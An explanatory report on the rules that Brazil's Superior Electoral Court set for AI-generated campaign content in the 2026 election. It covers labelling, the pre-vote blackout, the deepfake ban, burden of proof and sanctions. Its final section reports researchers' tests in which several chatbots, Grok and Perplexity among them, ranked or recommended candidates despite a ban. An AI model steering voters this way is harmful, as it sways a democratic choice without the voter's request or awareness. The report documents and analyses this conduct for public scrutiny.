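# Brazil's electoral court and AI-generated content in the 2026 election

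## Who makes the rules for Brazilian elections, and why did AI come under them?

Brazil held a general election in October 2026, with a first round on the 4th and a runoff on the 25th. The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE) runs the country's elections, writes the detailed rules that campaigns must follow, and is the highest court for disputes about those rules. Since 2024 the rules have covered synthetic content, meaning images, audio, video or text generated or altered with AI. The court tightened them in March 2026. On 1 September, in a case about an AI avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro, it defined what counts as a forbidden deepfake.

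One branch of Brazil's judiciary writes most of the country's campaign rules. In many democracies, a legislature or an electoral commission does this, and courts step in only when somebody complains. Much of the argument about whether Brazil's AI rules are legitimate stems from the choice to give this job to judges.

### How the court works

Brazil created its electoral courts in 1932, after long-running accusations of fraud, patronage and control of elections by local oligarchies. The aim was to stop politicians from running elections they stood to gain from. Ana Clara Fernandes Nunes, in *O poder normativo do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral e seus limites democráticos*, a recent law article on the Superior Electoral Court's rule-making power, notes that every constitution since 1934 has kept these courts, except the authoritarian one of 1937.

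The TSE has seven members. According to the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Structure* page, three come from the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's constitutional court, and two from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most other federal law. The President of the Republic appoints the other two, who are practising lawyers, from six names put forward by the Supreme Court. The TSE's president is always one of the Supreme Court members. Members serve two-year terms, with no more than two in a row. Because there is no separate career for electoral judges, those who come from other courts generally continue to work there.

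The bench therefore changes often, including during 2026. Justice Cármen Lúcia was president when the court approved the year's AI rules in March. A library leaflet from later in the year, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Tema eleitoral* (2026), lists Justice Nunes Marques as president. It includes Justice Dias Toffoli but not Cármen Lúcia, and the other six names are the same.

Below the TSE are the regional electoral courts (TREs), one for each state and one for the Federal District. Complaints about a presidential campaign go straight to the TSE, while complaints about candidates for governor or for a legislature start in the TRE. The procedure is very fast compared with ordinary courts. Under Article 96 of the Elections Law, which the regional court of Ceará (TRE-CE) reproduces with notes in *Lei n.º 9.504/1997 (Lei das Eleições)* (1997), the accused side has 48 hours to answer a complaint,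 and the judge then has 24 hours to decide. The loser has 24 hours to appeal, the other side has 24 hours to reply, and the full court has 48 hours to rule. If these deadlines are met, a dispute goes from first notice to a decision by the full court within a week.

Three legal terms recur in what follows, and it is easy to confuse them:

- A resolution is a decision of the full court that, in the sense relevant here, lays down general rules. It applies to everyone, before any dispute has arisen.
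- An injunction (*liminar*) is a provisional order in a single case. A judge grants it before the case is over, usually to stop some harm while the parties argue, and the judge or the full court can reverse it later.
- A thesis (*tese*) is a short statement of the legal rule that the judges draw from a case they have decided. Its purpose is to guide judges in later cases.

The difference between a resolution and a thesis matters because, under Article 105 of the Elections Law, only resolutions that the TSE publishes by 5 March of an election year apply to that year's vote. After that date, the court can still change what the rules mean in practice, but only by interpreting them in actual cases. That is why the September 2026 definition of a deepfake came from a lawsuit.

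### The 2026 calendar

The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) set the year's election dates in *Resolução nº 23.760* (2026), which it approved on 2 March, the same day as the AI rules. The calendar of the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, also lists 5 March as the last day for the TSE to issue its instructions.

Parties formally chose their candidates at internal conventions held between 20 July and 5 August, according to *Calendário eleitoral 2026*, a summary from TRE-SP, the regional court of São Paulo. Electoral propaganda, a neutral term in Brazilian law for any material that seeks votes, became lawful on 16 August. Until then, a party that had chosen a candidate could not ask the public to vote for that person, because doing so is unlawful early campaigning.

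The first round followed seven weeks later. According to *Eleições 2026* (2026), a guide from the national newspaper association, ANJ, for its members, voters elect the president, governors and senators by majority voting, and the federal Chamber of Deputies and the state and district assemblies by proportional voting. Only the races for president and governor go to a runoff if no candidate wins more than half of the valid votes.

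President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced in October 2025 that he would seek a fourth term. In December 2025, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro announced that his father, Jair Bolsonaro, had chosen him to run for president.

### From the 2024 rules to the 2026 rules

The TSE keeps its campaign rules in Resolution 23.610 of 2019 and amends them as new elections approach. It added rules on AI in February 2024 through Resolution 23.732, which it wrote with that year's mayoral and city council elections in mind. According to the regional news site Itabira Online (2024), the court changed its own rules because Congress had passed no general law on AI or social media. The amendment banned deepfakes in electoral propaganda, required campaigns to tell the audience when they had used AI, and made platforms jointly liable for some kinds of content if they failed to remove it immediately. Lucas Karam, a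 lawyer who specialises in digital law, told the site that the deepfake ban was total and applied even to candidates who wanted virtual clones of themselves.

Two years later, Brazil still had no general AI law. The Senate had passed a bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, which also had to approve it, had not. The preamble to the 2026 AI rules cites the Electoral Code and the Elections Law, but no statute on AI.

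Those rules are in the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which the court published together with the report and vote of Judge Nunes Marques. On 15 December 2025, Cármen Lúcia put him in charge of revising the court's election rules. He worked with a group that included officials from the court's anti-disinformation programme and its liaison with the national data protection authority. The TREs also sent suggestions. The court held a public hearing on the draft on 4 February 2026 and received proposals from a separate hearing with Indigenous peoples in the Amazonian city of Belém, the first of its kind.

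Nunes Marques counted 326 contributions from the hearing and the court's online system, the second-highest total for any of the year's draft resolutions. The same resolution also covers leaflets in Braille, airtime for Indigenous candidates and canvassing in public squares, and he did not say how many contributions concerned AI, so the total does not measure public interest in AI. He said the final draft included some of the suggestions but did not say which ones.

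The judges voted on 2 March, three days before the deadline. Nunes Marques presented the draft as a continuation of the 2024 text, which Cármen Lúcia had been responsible for. He denied that it was a package of measures to threaten and punish candidates. Among the AI provisions, he singled out a ban on new synthetic content around voting day, a ban on chatbots recommending candidates, and more liability for platforms. Cármen Lúcia asked whether anyone disagreed, and the resolution passed unanimously.

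The AI restrictions were part of a wider set of changes to the election rules. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reported for the state news agency Agência Brasil that the court had passed seven other election resolutions the week before, on subjects from opinion polls to transport for voters. He also reported that the judges loosened some rules the day they approved the AI restrictions. For example, they allowed spontaneous political expression in universities and schools before the official campaign, to avoid a repeat of earlier episodes of censorship.

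### Is the court legislating?

The unanimous vote did not settle an older dispute about whether the TSE may make rules like these. The court's rule-making power comes from statute, and the Constitution of 1988 does not expressly give the electoral courts such a power of their own. Article 23, IX of the Electoral Code of 1965 lets the TSE issue instructions for carrying out the code. Article 57-J of the Elections Law, which Congress added in 2017, directs the court to regulate the law's articles on internet campaigning in line with the technology that exists at each election. Under Article 105, the instructions must be regulatory in character, may not restrict rights, and may not create sanctions that the law does not already contain. Before issuing them, the court must hear the parties at a public hearing.

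Scholars agree that the electoral court (TSE) may fill in the details of a law, but they disagree about where detail ends and new law begins. Ana Clara Nunes sets out the two main positions among Brazilian scholars. José Jairo Gomes holds that the Constitution implicitly allows the TSE to fill gaps in legislation, so long as it never contradicts a statute. Eneida Desiree Salgado holds that the court may only issue administrative instructions for applying existing law, and that anything that adds to the legal order is unconstitutional. Brazil's Congress has passed no general law on AI, so a court rule on synthetic video could be valid under Gomes's view but is hard to justify under Salgado's.

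Nunes accepts the power but wants it tightly limited, mainly out of concern for democracy. Members of Congress argue in public, offer amendments and answer to voters. A working group and a handful of judges produce the TSE's resolutions, often shortly before an election, and the same judges later interpret them. She grants that hearings make the process more open, but says they can't replace a legislature.

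The resolution's timing raises a second problem. Article 16 of the Constitution says that a law changing the electoral process cannot apply to an election held within a year of its entry into force. This is meant to stop whoever holds power from rewriting the rules shortly before a vote. The court approved Resolution 23.755 seven months before the first round. Article 16 does not apply if the resolution merely spells out existing law, as the TSE's position implies, but if it is new law, it came about five months too late for 2026.

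The court says Congress delegated the power to it. Article 57-J is the best evidence for this, since a duty to keep up with technology makes little sense unless the court may deal with tools that Congress had not foreseen. Nunes Marques did not develop this argument in his vote. He cited Article 105 and said it requires the TSE to issue all the necessary instructions by 5 March. But the statute uses the word "may", and his ellipsis left out words including those that forbid the court to restrict rights or invent sanctions. The closing lines of an unopposed vote may not be the place for a full defence, but his vote never discusses whether the AI rules stay within those limits.

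The TSE has had firmer support from the Supreme Court. In October 2022, days before that year's presidential runoff, the TSE issued Resolution 23.714 against electoral disinformation, and the Prosecutor-General challenged it as unconstitutional. Justice Edson Fachin refused to suspend it, and the Prosecutor-General's office appealed (Procuradoria-Geral da República, 2022). In his vote before the full court, Fachin (2022) found that the TSE had not exceeded its rule-making power, and argued that judges should defer to it and allow some regulatory experimentation against disinformation. The Supreme Court upheld the resolution in a final ruling on 19 December 2023, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Office of the Prosecutor-General v. TSE Resolution No. 23.714/2022* (2025), an entry in a Columbia University case database.

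That precedent helps the TSE a great deal, but it does not cover everything in the 2026 rules. Fachin's 2022 vote was explicitly preliminary and relied on the runoff being only days away. The resolution he reviewed concerned disinformation, and Zimpel and Marques (2025), in *Ação direta de inconstitucionalidade 7261*, ask whether even that resolution amounted to prior censorship. A draft vote of February 2025 at the Supremo Tribunal Federal (2025) also favors the TSE. In it, a justice treated a TSE clause on television debates as ordinary regulation, even though the clause set a reference point that appears in no statute.

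The delegation argument seems strongest for the rules on what campaigns themselves may publish online, because that is the subject of the articles that the TSE has orders to regulate. It is weaker for the rules on technology companies, partly because a chatbot's answer to a voter's question is not obviously electoral propaganda. Congress has also already legislated on platforms. Article 57-B of the Elections Law makes a company that sells boosting (paid promotion of a post) liable for harm from the boosted content only if it ignores a specific court order. The resolution, however, requires platforms to remove some content without a court order. Nikolay Bispo, whose doctoral thesis Nunes quotes, argues that once Congress has legislated on a subject, the TSE may not alter its choice. A challenge to the 2026 rules on that ground would have to go to the Supreme Court, where three of the TSE's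 seven judges also sit.

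## What may a campaign make with AI, and what must it disclose?

The TSE's authority looks strongest over campaigns' own material, where its main AI rule is Article 9-B of Resolution 23.610. The article lets campaigns use AI for most purposes if they tell the audience. Two bans apply even to labeled material. Article 9-C forbids fabricated falsehoods and deepfakes at any time, and a paragraph the court added to Article 9-B in March 2026 forbids most new AI material about candidates in the days around the vote.

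According to an interview in Correio Braziliense (2026), the 2026 rules keep the 2024 structure with some additions, including a field where campaigns declare their use of AI when they pay to boost content.

### What triggers the labelling duty

Under the wording the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral approved in March, the duty to disclose applies to electoral propaganda of any kind that uses multimedia content generated with AI "or equivalent technology". It covers using the technology to create, replace, omit, merge or superimpose images or sounds, or to change their speed. The 2024 version mentioned only AI, so the added phrase makes it harder for a campaign to argue that its editing software isn't covered.

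The disclosure requirement applies whether or not the material could fool anyone. An AI-generated cartoon of a candidate as a superhero needs a label, just as a realistic AI-generated street scene does. A campaign that uses AI to slow down a clip of a rival so that the rival seems drunk must disclose that too, and may be breaking Article 9-C.

It is less clear whether the disclosure rule covers text. The newspaper O Popular reported that it does, and the general definition of synthetic content in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.610, de 18 de dezembro de 2019* (2019) includes text. But Article 9-B refers to multimedia content and lists only operations on images or sounds. On that wording, a candidate can read out a speech drafted by a chatbot without disclosing that AI was used.

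A campaign may also use a chatbot or an avatar to talk to voters if it makes the same disclosure. Paragraph 3 of the article, which the TSE wrote in 2024, forbids campaigns from simulating a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. For example, a party's messaging assistant can explain the candidate's health policy but cannot answer as if the candidate were typing.

Under Article 33 of the resolution, the propaganda rules do not apply to messages that individuals send by consent, in private or in restricted groups. A voter who forwards an unlabelled AI clip to a family WhatsApp group therefore breaks none of the rules described here, although the campaign that made the clip may have broken them.

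### What the label says and where it goes

The label must disclose that the content was fabricated or manipulated and which technology was used. "Altered image" alone would omit the technology. The article does not specify how detailed this must be, so it is unclear whether "made with AI" is enough or whether the campaign should name the kind of tool, or even the product. The notice must also be explicit, prominent and accessible, which seems to rule out tiny print in the last frame of a video.

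Its position depends on the format:

- In audio, such as a radio spot or a voice message, the notice comes at the start.
- A still image carries a visible label or watermark, and its audio description, the spoken version for blind people, repeats the information.
- A video needs both: a notice at the start and a label on the image, with the audio description to match.
- In print, the notice appears on every page or side that uses the AI content.

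Under the print rule, a folded leaflet with an AI picture on the front and another on the back needs two notices. On radio, the notice takes up airtime that the campaign would otherwise use to ask for votes.

A campaign that pays to boost a post will also see a new declaration field. Paragraph 5 requires every application provider (the legal term for a company that runs an online service, such as a social network) to offer this field if it sells political boosting. Under the same paragraph, the ordinary labelling requirements still apply, so filling in the field does not replace the label.

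### Edits that need no label

Paragraph 2 exempts three kinds of content from disclosure. The first is adjustments that improve the quality of an image or sound. The second is graphic elements of a campaign's visual identity, including logos and the short idents that open and close its broadcasts. The third is marketing techniques that campaigns customarily use, and the article gives the example of a montage that makes candidates and supporters appear together in a single photograph.

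Without these exemptions, nearly everything would need a label, because ordinary phones and editing programs now use AI to sharpen pictures and clean up sound. But the boundaries are unclear. Removing wind noise from a speech is a quality fix, while removing the boos also makes the sound cleaner but omits something that happened, and "omit" is one of the operations that trigger the duty to label. An AI-made ident needs no label, but a full-length AI campaign song probably does, because it creates sounds and is hard to describe as an ident.

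The montage exemption is the oddest of the three. A candidate for state deputy may appear in a composite photo beside a popular presidential candidate without ever having met that person, and the picture can easily make voters think they have met. The court evidently decided that Brazilians are used to such pictures. But "customary" has no fixed meaning, and as AI spreads, campaigns can argue that more and more of their uses of it are customary.

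### The blackout period

In his vote, Nunes Marques said that paragraph 3-A, the ban around voting day, was meant to keep unwelcome surprises out of the most critical period of the election. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, an analysis by three Brazilian civil-society groups, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) suppose that the court had a case from Argentina in mind. Hours before the 2025 legislative election in the city of Buenos Aires, an AI-generated video falsely showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn and asking people to vote for a rival. There was very little time left to correct it.

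The ban applies only to new content, so AI clips that a campaign posted earlier may stay online. The Elections Law has a similar rule for voting day, when publishing new campaign content online is a crime but older posts may remain. Paragraph 3-A also forbids republishing new content, so a supporter may not repost an AI clip that first appeared during the blackout. Reposting a clip from September is probably lawful because it is not new, but the text could be clearer.

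The ban applies only if the content also uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or a "public figure", which the article does not define. An AI video of an imaginary nurse praising a health programme falls outside the ban if no candidate or well-known person appears in it. In his vote, Nunes Marques describes the rule as covering content that *modifies* a person's image, voice or statements, but the paragraph's wording is wider and covers content that *uses* them. Under that wording, a campaign could not post a genuine photo of a candidate on an AI-generated background, even though the candidate's image is unchanged.

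The blackout applies whether or not the campaign pays for distribution. Since 2024 the court has banned all paid boosting of electoral propaganda online from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, so the blackout mainly adds a ban on free posts. Labeling the content does not exempt it, because under paragraph 3-A the blackout applies even to content that meets every other requirement of the article.

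The exemptions may not help either, because paragraph 2 lifts the labelling duty and the rules on label placement but does not mention the blackout. On a literal reading, a campaign that made a group montage with AI could publish it without a label in September, but could not publish it for the first time on or after 2 October. The same reading could also cover a candidate's selfie that a phone had automatically sharpened. The resolution offers a way to exclude the selfie, because it defines synthetic content as material that technology has generated or *significantly* modified, but the montage is harder to exclude.

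#### When it starts and ends

The paragraph sets the period as the 72 hours before and the 24 hours after the *término do pleito*, the end of the vote. According to the official calendar, which TRE-PR, the regional court of Paraná, reproduces, polling stations on 4 October opened at 8:00 and closed at 17:00, Brasília time. Counting from the close, the first blackout ran from 17:00 on Thursday 1 October to 17:00 on Monday 5 October. With the same voting hours on 25 October, the second ran from 17:00 on Thursday 22 October to 17:00 on Monday 26 October. Between the two, campaigns still in the race could publish labelled AI content again for 17 days.

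Press reports differed on when the 72-hour period starts. O Popular (2026), in a separate article, counted back from the end of voting. Yuge (2026), in *Tribunal Superior Eleitoral aperta regras contra deepfakes e desinformação*, counted back from the opening of the polls, which makes the start nine hours earlier. Richter wrote only of 72 hours "before the election".

The TSE's calendar lists 1 October and 22 October as the dates from which the ban applies, but gives no time of day. A campaign could reasonably read this as covering the whole of each Thursday, starting at midnight. The calendar also counts the older boosting ban in full days. It converts "48 hours before" into Friday and Saturday, and lets campaigns pay for boosting until the end of Thursday.

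| Counting 72 hours back from | Start, first round | Start, runoff | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close of voting (17:00) | 1 October, 17:00 | 22 October, 17:00 | 96 hours |
| Opening of voting (8:00) | 1 October, 8:00 | 22 October, 8:00 | 105 hours |
| Start of voting day (midnight) | 1 October, 0:00 | 22 October, 0:00 | 113 hours |

The resolution's wording favours counting from the close of voting, since it measures both the 72 hours and the 24 from "the end of the vote". But the calendar is also an official text, so a careful campaign would have stopped at midnight. The gap of up to 17 hours had some practical importance because 1 October was also the last day for rallies, paid boosting and free election broadcasts on radio and television. A new AI clip of a candidate posted at noon that day was lawful under one reading and unlawful under the other two.

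The end time is clearer, because it is 17:00 on the Monday under all three readings. In the calendar, paid boosting resumes at the same hour after the first round. The extra day covers the count and the announcement of results, which began at 17:00 on the Sunday.

#### Does it add anything to the deepfake ban?

Boselli and colleagues doubt that the four-day blackout adds much. Article 9-C already forbids synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate, even with that person's permission. If judges apply those words literally, much of what the blackout prohibits is unlawful all year. The three groups think the court probably wanted to stop even lawful, labelled material as a precaution, but they question the drafting.

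The deepfake ban and the blackout overlap only partly, because the ban covers only audio and video, while the blackout also covers still images. The blackout became more important on 1 September, when the court narrowed the meaning of "deepfake", because any AI content that decision made lawful still had to stop on 1 October.

### How a complainant proves a breach

Someone who complains about a campaign video normally has to prove that it breaks the rules. This can be difficult with AI, because the rival campaign has the original files and a good synthetic voice may give no audible sign that it is fake. Article 9-I, also new in 2026, therefore lets the judge reverse the burden of proof.

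In cases about synthetic content, the judge may shift the burden of proof to the accused side if technical difficulty would make proving the manipulation excessively burdensome for the complainant. The judge must give reasons for doing so. The accused side must then prove that the content is lawful by showing how it used AI, at which stages of production, and that the information in the material is true.

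Boselli and colleagues call the rule well intentioned, but worry that campaigns will use it against genuine recordings. A candidate caught on video saying something embarrassing could claim the video is fake and leave the opponent to prove it is real. Ordinary editing on a phone or laptop leaves no log that a court can audit, and someone who only reposted a clip may not have access to the original. The groups also point out that many popular AI tools keep no verifiable record of what they generate.

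Article 9-I offers some protection against this, since the judge has discretion and must justify using it. A sensible judge would ask for some sign of AI before shifting the burden of proof, but the text does not require one. Its condition is that manipulation be difficult to prove, which is also the case when none occurred. A campaign that made an authentic video without AI cannot show at which stages it used AI, and it would have to find its evidence within the 48 hours it has to answer.

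The requirement to prove truth is hard to apply to AI content that makes no factual claim. If a candidate publishes a labelled AI image of a metro line that she promises to build, there is nothing yet to verify, and a judge would have to read this part of the rule loosely.

Article 9-J allows electoral courts to sign agreements with universities and other bodies that employ specialists in digital forensics and AI, who can then work on election cases. Candidates and parties may still hire experts from elsewhere. Boselli and colleagues welcome the article because they expect it to make decisions faster and better reasoned, and to give researchers more access to election data. However, it doesn't require any court to have an agreement in place before the campaign, and it sets no deadline for an expert's report. A judge who has 24 hours to decide may therefore have to do so without a report.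 Automatic detectors are a poor substitute, since the three groups describe them as error-prone and unreliable when they are the only expert evidence.

### What a campaign risks

The most immediate consequence of breaking the labelling duty or the blackout is removal of the content. Paragraph 4 of Article 9-B requires it to come down at once, either on the application provider's own initiative or on a judge's order. Under the same paragraph, the provider or a judge can shut down a campaign chatbot that poses as the candidate.

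It is not always clear when a campaign can be fined. Under Article 9-H of the resolution, removing content does not prevent a judge from also imposing the fine in Article 57-D of the Elections Law, which runs from R$5,000 to R$30,000. Article 9-H covers several violations, including fabricated falsehoods and deepfakes, but does not mention the labeling requirement in Article 9-B. A campaign that only forgets a label can therefore argue that no fine applies. Even fining a campaign for a signed deepfake requires a broad reading of the statute, because Congress wrote Article 57-D to punish anonymous posts. The ban on inventing sanctions makes that reading harder to defend.

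The most serious penalty is losing the candidacy or, after the election, the seat. Under Article 9-C, this penalty applies to fabricated falsehoods and deepfakes, which count as abuse of political power and misuse of the media. Paragraph 4 of Article 9-B allows judges to examine labelling and blackout breaches under Article 9-C as well. In separate rules on electoral offences, the TSE (2026) went further, declaring that using synthetic content in violation of electoral rules is misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, also abuse of political and economic power.

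In practice, the law sets a higher bar than that sentence, which read literally puts a candidacy at risk over one unlabelled picture. A court can take away a candidacy or mandate for abuse only after a separate, slower lawsuit called an electoral judicial investigation. The Ineligibility Law of 1990 requires the court to consider how serious the circumstances were, but not to find that the conduct changed the result. If it finds abuse, it can also bar those responsible from standing for eight years. A long run of undisclosed AI attack videos with a large audience might meet this test, but a missing watermark almost certainly would not.

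The Electoral Code also makes it a crime to knowingly spread false claims about parties or candidates that could influence voters. The same penalties apply to anyone who produces, offers or sells a video containing such claims. Leaving the label off a truthful video is not a crime, because the offence requires a falsehood.

### An example: a cloned narrator

Suppose a candidate for governor of the Federal District wants a one-minute video about hospital waiting times. The campaign hires a professional narrator, records a few minutes of her voice, and clones it with AI so that it can produce new versions without bringing her back to the studio. The narrator agrees to this in a signed contract. The video uses real footage of the candidate visiting a hospital.

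The labelling duty applies because AI created the narration. None of the exemptions fits. The cloned voice does more than improve a recording's quality, it isn't a logo or an ident, and it is hard to call customary. The campaign must open the video with a notice that AI voice-cloning software produced the narration, keep a label on the screen, and include the same information in the audio description. If it boosts the video, it must also declare the use of AI in the platform's form.

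The narrator's consent does not remove every risk, because the deepfake ban covers even authorised copies of a voice. Before September, the TSE (2026) treated AI-manipulated endorsements by Taylor Swift and other celebrities as unlawful without requiring proof that they could mislead voters. The narrower definition of 1 September is directly relevant to a case like the narrator's. To be safe, a campaign could use a synthetic voice that imitates nobody, though it would still need the label.

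The campaign can publish the labelled video on 20 September, provided that the clone does not count as a deepfake, but it cannot publish it for the first time on 2 October. Although the narrator is neither a candidate nor a public figure, the blackout seems to apply because the video uses the candidate's image and AI produced part of it.

Now suppose an editor exports a shorter version on 20 September and leaves out the label. The regional court's campaign handbook, TRE-DF's *Cartilha da Propaganda Eleitoral 2026* (2026), describes an office that organises and oversees propaganda in the Federal District, including the campaign's material. A rival files a complaint with the court, alleging that the narrator is artificial, and asks for an injunction to take the video down.

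The rival has only the published video and cannot easily prove that the voice is a clone. If the judge shifts the burden of proof to the campaign, it must produce the narrator's contract, the original recording, the script and the editing files. These would show that people wrote the words and AI only voiced them, but they would also confirm that the video should have been labeled. Because Article 9-I requires proof that the information is true, the campaign also needs a source for its figures on hospital waiting times, even if the complaint was only about the voice.

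If the figures are accurate and the clone is not a deepfake, the campaign will probably have to take down the short version and will repost it with a label. If the judge decides that the clone is a deepfake, even the long version was illegal despite its label, and the judge can impose a fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000. The candidate could lose the election over this only if the rival brought the slower lawsuit and showed something much more serious than one careless export.

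## What are chatbots forbidden to say about candidates?

The candidate for governor in that example could also put a chatbot on her website. It may praise her hospital plan and ask for votes, as long as it carries the AI notice and doesn't pose as her or any other real person. Those limits come from paragraph 3 of Article 9-B and apply to the campaign.

General assistants such as ChatGPT may not take sides when a voter asks about a candidate, although a campaign's own bot may be as partisan as the campaign likes. The ban is in Paragraph 1-C of Article 28, which the court added in March 2026, and it applies to companies that offer AI systems.

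The two rules can conflict when a campaign builds its bot on a model rented from a company such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Read literally, paragraph 1-C would forbid OpenAI to supply a bot that recommends the candidate. The court can hardly have meant this, since it wrote Article 9-B on the assumption that campaigns would use such bots, but the resolution doesn't explain how the two rules fit together.

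### The ban on general assistants

Under the text that the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral approved, a company that offers an AI system may not do any of the following, even if the user asks:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties;
- give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, whether directly or indirectly;
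- create or alter photos, videos or other audiovisual material with sex, nudity or pornography involving a candidate;
- produce electoral advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

Nunes Marques, who wrote the draft, briefly justified the ban on recommendations, saying it would stop algorithms from interfering in how voters decide. Earlier in the same vote, he had praised "real world" campaigning, such as handing out leaflets in public squares, as immune to algorithms and to the manipulation common online. He cited no evidence that a chatbot had ever influenced an election. He justified the ban on sexual images as protecting the dignity of candidates, particularly women.

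The ban on sexual images protects men as well as women, and it has no exception for satire or for a candidate who consents. It covers only audiovisual material, so a company would have to check the other items to see whether a written sexual insult is banned. A 2021 Brazilian law defines political violence against women as any act or omission meant to prevent, hinder or restrict women's political rights. An AI-written advert telling voters that a candidate should stay at home because she is a mother would probably meet that definition.

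Companies can block nude images of candidates with a fairly simple filter. The first two items are much harder to obey, because almost any useful answer about an election involves choosing which candidates to name and in what order.

The date when the ban began to apply is also debatable. The resolution took effect on publication in March, and paragraph 1-C has no start date of its own. But the paragraph protects "candidates", and elsewhere the resolution uses a separate word for people who only intend to run. A company could therefore argue that there were no candidates to rank before the party conventions, which began on 20 July. This argument is not very strong, because the paragraph also protects parties, but it is still relevant because several of the tests described below took place before the conventions.

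### Three questions a voter might ask

A chatbot that answers "Who should I vote for?" by naming any candidate has recommended a vote and broken the rule. In May, researchers asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo. Its answer was safe on any reading of the rule, because it declined to recommend anyone and instead suggested comparing the candidates' plans and records and consulting the TSE and the regional court.

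Claude, made by Anthropic, gave an answer that month that was more informative but less clearly permitted. Asked for the best candidate for president, it also declined to choose, but it then summarised the polls, with Lula in the lead and Flávio Bolsonaro as his main opponent. A list in order of poll results is literally a ranking, though it is also news, and would be a factual answer to a voter who asked who was ahead. But this voter had asked who was *best*, and could easily take the poll summary as an answer to that question.

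Perplexity, an AI search engine, went further when asked for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo. It called Tarcísio de Freitas, the current governor, the strongest name, partly because a prediction market, where people bet on future events, gave him an 82.5% chance. In April, Brazil's National Monetary Council had banned the sale of such bets on elections. The researchers thought "strongest name" went beyond describing the race and came close to a recommendation.

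A request to "compare their tax plans" is easier to handle, because the rule does not forbid comparing. An assistant can set out each candidate's proposals under the same headings and link to the sources, but it breaks the rule if it adds that one plan is the fairest. A question like "Which plan would cost the government least?" is less clear-cut, since an honest answer ranks the candidates, but by a measure that anyone can check. Leaving candidates out is also risky. If the voter asks about "the candidates" and the assistant compares only Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, it arguably prioritises those two.

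A chatbot's answer can also start with information and end with advice. In May, researchers asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which presidential candidate was best on crime. Its reply ended with a "practical recommendation" of Ronaldo Caiado, a former governor of Goiás, for his proven record in reducing violence in a state, and of Flávio Bolsonaro for voters who wanted a tougher national policy. Grok could legitimately report Caiado's record, at least if it was accurate, but the rule forbids recommending a candidate.

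"Which candidate is closest to my views?" is the hardest of the three questions because the voter supplies the criteria and the chatbot only does the matching. A direct answer still puts one candidate above the others, and the words "even if the user asks" leave little room for that. A cautious assistant would show where every candidate stands on the issues the voter listed and let the voter do the matching. This may make little practical difference, since a table of five issues would quickly show which candidate agrees with the voter on four.

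Voters have some reason to distrust the match in any case. Agência FAPESP, the news agency of São Paulo's research foundation, describes a study of 21 AI models published in *Scientific Reports*. When the researchers gave no information about the user's politics, 20 models fell left of the midpoint on their scale, some only just, and Grok 4.1 fell to the right. When they included the user's position, all 21 models' answers shifted towards it, by different amounts. If chatbots do the same when they describe candidates, two voters could get different accounts of the same person.

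An answer is safest if it covers every candidate under the same headings, attributes any judgement to a source, and lists the names in an order that carries no meaning. People can interpret the rule differently for polls, cost estimates and personalised matches.

### How chatbots answered Brazilian voters

Researchers and journalists tested chatbots repeatedly during 2026. The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a research centre, ran the longest series of tests. Its *Boca de IA* (2026) describes the first round, in March, before the court published the rule. The researchers opened a new free account on each service and put each question in a new conversation, so that earlier chats could not affect the answers. They asked who the presidential candidates were, whom to vote for, and who would be the best president, in general and on crime, health and the economy.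 They also asked who would be the best governor in each of five states, and whether the voting system could be trusted.

ITS Rio repeated the exercise in May with slightly different questions. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reports the fourth round, which ran from 2 to 6 July and covered the races for governor in all 26 states and the Federal District. The table gives the share of answers that ranked candidates, by the researchers' definition.

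| Chatbot | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini (Google) | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

The average rose after the court banned ranking, although the ban was meant to lower it. But the figures don't show that companies became more willing to advise voters.

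The samples were small. The May percentages are consistent with 11 answers per chatbot, so one answer changed a chatbot's score by nine points, and Grok's fall from 100% to 82% probably came from two answers. The July percentages are consistent with about 33 answers per chatbot. The mix of questions also changed. Fewer than half of the May answers were about races for governor, but most of the July answers were. In July, the chatbots ranked candidates more often for governor (93%) than for president (81%), so the change in questions may account for some of the rise between May and July.

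Meta AI's jump probably has a separate cause. In March it was blocking questions about the election. In early April Meta replaced the underlying model, and ITS Rio suggests this may explain the change.

The results depend most on how the ban is defined. ITS Rio found the four verbs "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" unclear, and there was no settled case law, so it counted any ranking as forbidden, whatever the criterion. In July it also counted answers that presented one name as the favourite, gave one candidate more prominence, or mentioned only a few candidates without a reason. Claude scored 100% under this definition because, whenever the researchers asked it for the best candidate in July, it declined to give an opinion but then gave an overview that put the candidates in some order. Its score would be far lower if only answers that steer the voter towards someone counted.

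The share of answers that referred voters to official sources, such as the TSE or a party's website, rose from 12% in March to 30% in May, a change the court would have wanted. Gemini's share rose from 8% to 58%, mostly because it ended more answers with advice to consult the electoral courts, but it still ranked candidates in those answers.

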